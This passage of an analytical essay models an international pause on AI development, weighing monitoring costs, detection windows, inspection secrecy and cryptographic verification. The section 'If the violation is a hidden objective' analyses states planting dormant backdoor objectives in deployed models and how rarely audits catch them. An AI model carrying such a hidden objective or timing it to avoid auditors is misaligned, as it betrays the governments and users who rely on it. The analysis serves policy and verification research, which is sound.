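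Closely matched rivals have less time for detection. A follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which is more than either side would accept at a cost of 27. At half that cost, they could at least begin monitoring.

An agreement can also last longer if both countries commit to equal safety research during the pause and can verify it, because this makes a joint pause safer and therefore more valuable. In Gan's example, cutting the chance of catastrophe during a pause from 10 to 6.8 per cent keeps cooperation going until month 25.5.

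### A year or a decade?

Plan A's pause lasts five years, more than three times as long as cooperation in Gan's baseline. Its designers think a cheat would need much longer than 12 months to gain a decisive advantage. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the plan, gives their estimate that the two governments could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips. They think a secret project running on the remaining 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade.

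The two estimates differ mainly because Gan's window closes when the follower overtakes the leader's frozen position, while the Plan A estimate runs until a secret project could dominate. Gan acknowledges that overtaking may not be decisive. In his calculation, if the follower starts cheating on the first day and the leader waits out all 36 months, the leader still reaches the final level of capability first, at month 39.6. His 12-month window matters only if a temporary lead is valuable, perhaps because the follower could use it before the leader recovered.

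Leaked ideas matter to both estimates. According to one reply on behalf of the plan in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, algorithms spread to secret projects but chips do not. Plan A therefore lets AI improve mainly through more computing power and holds back new algorithms. In Gan's model, the follower takes almost 15 months to catch up, instead of 12, if it absorbs the leader's ideas at half the rate.

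The date of 18.9 months depends on assumed values and is not a forecast. Gan says that no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and control, and he calls his other national values illustrative. Small changes in the assumptions can move the date by months. If the leader could expect to win 55 per cent of the control in an open race instead of half, the follower would gain less from the pause, and cooperation would end at month 10.8. Gan derives only the follower's window. He sets the leader's at 12 months, and letting it shrink too can bring the end of cooperation forward to month 12.4. He also assumes that monitors never raise a false alarm.

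The cost of 27 has no basis in real prices either. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* estimates that tapping the cables between an AI data centre and the outside world would cost less than 0.01 per cent of the price of the data centre. Tapping the traffic inside is harder, and the estimate doesn't include inspectors or the search for hidden sites. The equipment may be a small part of what monitoring costs a government.

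### Would anyone restart the race?

Deterrence in Gan's model depends on how the country that complied responds to a timely finding that its rival cheated. It can resume development and get *R*, or keep waiting and get *S*, and it restarts only if *R* is larger. Restarting wins back half of the control, worth 4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.2 after allowing for the 40 per cent chance of catastrophe. It also adds 0.6 in development costs and 20 percentage points to the chance of losing a life worth 1, a total loss of 0.8. The threat to restart is credible because the gain is larger than the loss.

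If a race is dangerous enough, the threat to race stops being credible. Gan assumes milder risks than those in the scenario he borrows from the AI Futures Project, where a race that starts at once carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe. At that risk, half of the control would be worth only 4 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4, less than the extra development cost alone. The leader would rather let the follower win than join such a race, and because the follower would know this, no amount of monitoring could deter cheating. Six months of safety research during the pause would lower the risk enough to make the threat credible. With the scenario's risks, the countries can sustain cooperation only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

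### If the violation is a hidden objective

A rival that trains a hidden objective into a model avoids most of the drawbacks of cheating in Gan's model. It doesn't need a secret research programme, and a planted loyalty in a model of ordinary ability need not raise the chance of a catastrophe. Suppose the objective takes no extra resources, adds no risk and eventually wins the rival complete control. Keeping Gan's other values, success is worth 0.9 × (1 + 4) − 0.2 = 4.3 instead of 3.2. Deterring the rival then requires a detection probability of (4.3 − 2.5)/(4.3 − 1.0), or 55 per cent. If the objective only raises the rival's share of control from half to three quarters, success is worth 3.4 and the threshold is 38 per cent. Both thresholds are higher than the 32 per cent needed to deter a secret advance. The automated investigator in the AuditBench experiments succeeded 22 per cent of the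 time on the best-concealed models.

The window for detection also no longer depends on growth in computing power, because extra chips hardly help a rival that needs only a little fine-tuning. Before the model is released, the auditor can undo the violation completely by blocking the release. Afterwards, the window depends on how quickly people come to rely on the model and on when the hidden objective starts to affect its behavior.

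An objective can stay dormant for years, which gives the auditor time to examine the stored weights again with better tools. But a dormant objective produces no new evidence, whereas a secret training programme uses chips and electricity every day, which gives monitors repeated chances to notice it. The rival may also be able to choose when the objective becomes active.

Suppose the first audit has a 22 per cent chance of finding the hidden objective, and each yearly re-examination has a 15 per cent chance of finding it if earlier audits missed it. The overall chance of detection reaches 38 per cent after about 16 months and 55 per cent after about 40. A rival that expects to use its objective within the first year therefore faces little risk from either audit. One that must wait several years, for instance until another government's ministries depend on the model, faces a much greater risk.

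The threat to restart the race is also much weaker against a hidden objective than against a secret capability programme. Waiting after discovering a secret programme lets it succeed, but a rival can remove a hidden objective once auditors discover it, and the pause is then still worth 2.5 to both sides. Ending the agreement would bring the auditor only 1.0. By the same arithmetic, an auditor that suspected a second, undiscovered objective of the most powerful kind would do better to restart only if it were more than 83 per cent sure the objective existed.

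A rival that foresees this will expect to lose only its objective, so its loss *L* is close to zero and the threshold is close to 100 per cent. Deterring hidden objectives therefore requires a separate penalty that the auditor would be willing to impose while keeping the agreement. If that penalty reduces the rival's payoff by 1.0, the threshold for the objective worth 3.4 is 0.9/1.9, or 47 per cent.

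### What inspectors learn along the way

In Gan's model, the cost of monitoring includes only resources. He notes that the model leaves out an older explanation for the scarcity of arms control, by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman. In their 2020 article *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, they argue that an agreement needs enough transparency to show that each side is complying, but that this transparency can expose weaknesses an enemy could exploit. If no level of access can provide enough reassurance without exposing too much, the two sides keep building weapons even though both would be better off stopping.

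Adding the value of lost secrets to Gan's cost leaves little room for an agreement. With a 12-month window, no agreement can start if the total cost per unit of monitoring is above 47. If the resources cost 27, an agreement can't start if the exposed secrets are worth more than 20.

How much an inspection exposes depends on the technology. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) summarises work by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe on two features that affect this. Inspectors need deeper access when they can't easily tell military uses from civilian ones, and they see more secrets when the technology is used throughout a country's economy and armed forces. Daley describes Vaynman and Volpe's comparison of missiles in silos, which are large, fixed and visible from outside, with biotechnology, where the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon.

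Monitoring a large training run falls between the two. The data centre is easy to see, but Daley points out that a monitor checking how it uses its chips may also learn how fast the country can mobilise computing power and which sites support national security work. An audit for hidden objectives is closer to the biotechnology case. The models most worth corrupting are those that companies and ministries already use, and the auditor needs the weights and training data, the developer's most valuable secrets.

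Daley argues that better technology can worsen the problem, although one might hope it would let inspectors find more while seeing less. AI systems that find violations in monitoring data can also infer things such as how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's chips are. A state deciding what to hand over also has to consider what future systems might extract from stored records.

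He describes a loop in which fear of spying makes a state restrict the data it provides, and the missing data leaves doubt about whether it is complying. Domestic opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which require more access and so increase the fear of spying.

A better monitor can help or hurt, depending on how much its detection improves relative to its spying. Suppose half of Gan's cost of 27 is money and half is exposed secrets, and new software doubles the number of findings from the same data. If the software reveals no additional secrets, the cost per finding halves and the pause lasts until month 31.8. If it also triples the damage from exposed secrets, the gain disappears. If it multiplies that damage by six, the two sides can't agree at all. Daley's warning is sound, but in this example spying would have to improve considerably more than detection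 for the new software to hurt.

Daley also doubts that a late finding is worth much. If monitors discover a forbidden training run after the rival has trained and copied the model, they provide "information, not a warning". He would check training while it happens, allow quick challenges and set graduated penalties, beginning with closer inspection or the suspension of market access. These milder penalties also suit a hidden objective, because an auditor can impose them without giving up the agreement.

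### Checks that reveal only the answer

Cryptographic methods let one side run an agreed program on its private data so that the other side sees only the result and can verify that it is genuine. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that this removes much of the conflict between checking and secrecy. Both sides can read the program beforehand and confirm that it passes on only the answer, whereas human inspectors remember whatever they see.

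He reports a demonstration in which OpenMined, a nonprofit, worked with the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic. They jointly inspected code, then ran it on private data from more than one organisation without any of them revealing its data to the others. The auditor's tests can stay private in the same way.

The demonstration relied on confidential computing, a security feature of recent AI chips. Harack thinks it is good enough for commercial models but acknowledges that it was not designed to withstand attack by a great power. For state secrets he proposes a data centre that both sides guard, which would serve much the same purpose as the sealed area in Cankaya's 2026 design. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues estimate that with serious effort, states could verify rules about data-centre AI within a few years. Alexander estimates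 that the technology for Plan A is one to two years away.

These methods work best when both sides can write the check as a program that gives a short answer, such as whether a training run stayed under a limit. An automated investigator looking for hidden objectives could also run inside the sealed data centre, but it would have to report more than a guilty verdict, because other governments would want evidence before supporting a penalty. That evidence might be transcripts of the model's behaviour or examples from its training data, which the rival wants to protect. The two sides could agree to release such material only after an alarm, which would keep most audits private. But every false alarm would then expose some of an honest rival's secrets.

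Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects to calling Plan A "trustless". Each side still has to trust the initial chip count, the monitoring equipment and the people who settle disputes, and to believe that the other won't use inspections to gather intelligence. Daley accepts that some leakage is unavoidable. He wants the inspected side to be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and disclosed, and wants independent teams to test how much leaks when an inspector combines many small answers. He says it is still only a conjecture that this kind of monitoring can hold up against a hostile state.

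### When winning the race looks like losing

All of Gan's results assume that a successful breakout is better than a joint pause. Katzke and Futerman reject that assumption for artificial superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability at almost everything. They argue that anyone who wants to race for it must believe it would give its owner a decisive military advantage. But if it would give that advantage, rivals have reason to attack the project before it is finished, losing control of the system would be disastrous for its maker, and the few people in command of it could overthrow their own government. A rational state would then prefer that nobody built it.

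Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, in which each country wants to hold back as long as it expects the other to. In their illustration, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If a country thinks the other will hold back with probability *x*, holding back is worth 10*x* on average and racing is worth 2*x* + (1 − *x*), so holding back is better whenever *x* is above one in nine. Verification only has to provide that much confidence, which is why Katzke and Futerman say it "could be far from perfect".

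The same change can happen in Gan's model. A lone breakout is worth 5 × (1 − the chance of catastrophe) − 0.8, which falls below 2.5 once the chance of catastrophe is above 34 per cent. A government that believed the risk was that high would not cheat even if nobody was watching. Gan assumes 20 per cent, so the countries in his model would not need monitoring if their leaders put the risk more than 14 percentage points higher.

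The argument therefore depends on those beliefs. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it doesn't. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. Verification that cut the second risk below 10 per cent would reverse the decision. But a government that trusted its engineers completely would put the first risk near zero, and almost no verification would be good enough. Neither government can easily confirm that the other fears losing control, since a government that planned to cheat would also claim to fear it.

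Katzke and Futerman limit their optimism to superintelligence. They expect arms control for AI in general to fail, because its military and civilian uses are almost impossible to tell apart and both will be everywhere. Hidden objectives in today's kinds of models are part of that harder problem. A rival that slants the advice another country receives doesn't have to build anything it might lose control of, and the other side has no large construction site to attack. The rival gains more by cheating successfully than by complying, so the prisoner's dilemma returns. Two governments that both feared superintelligence might need little verification to keep a pause, but still need to detect around 40 or 50 per cent of the objectives that either could hide in the models they go on using.
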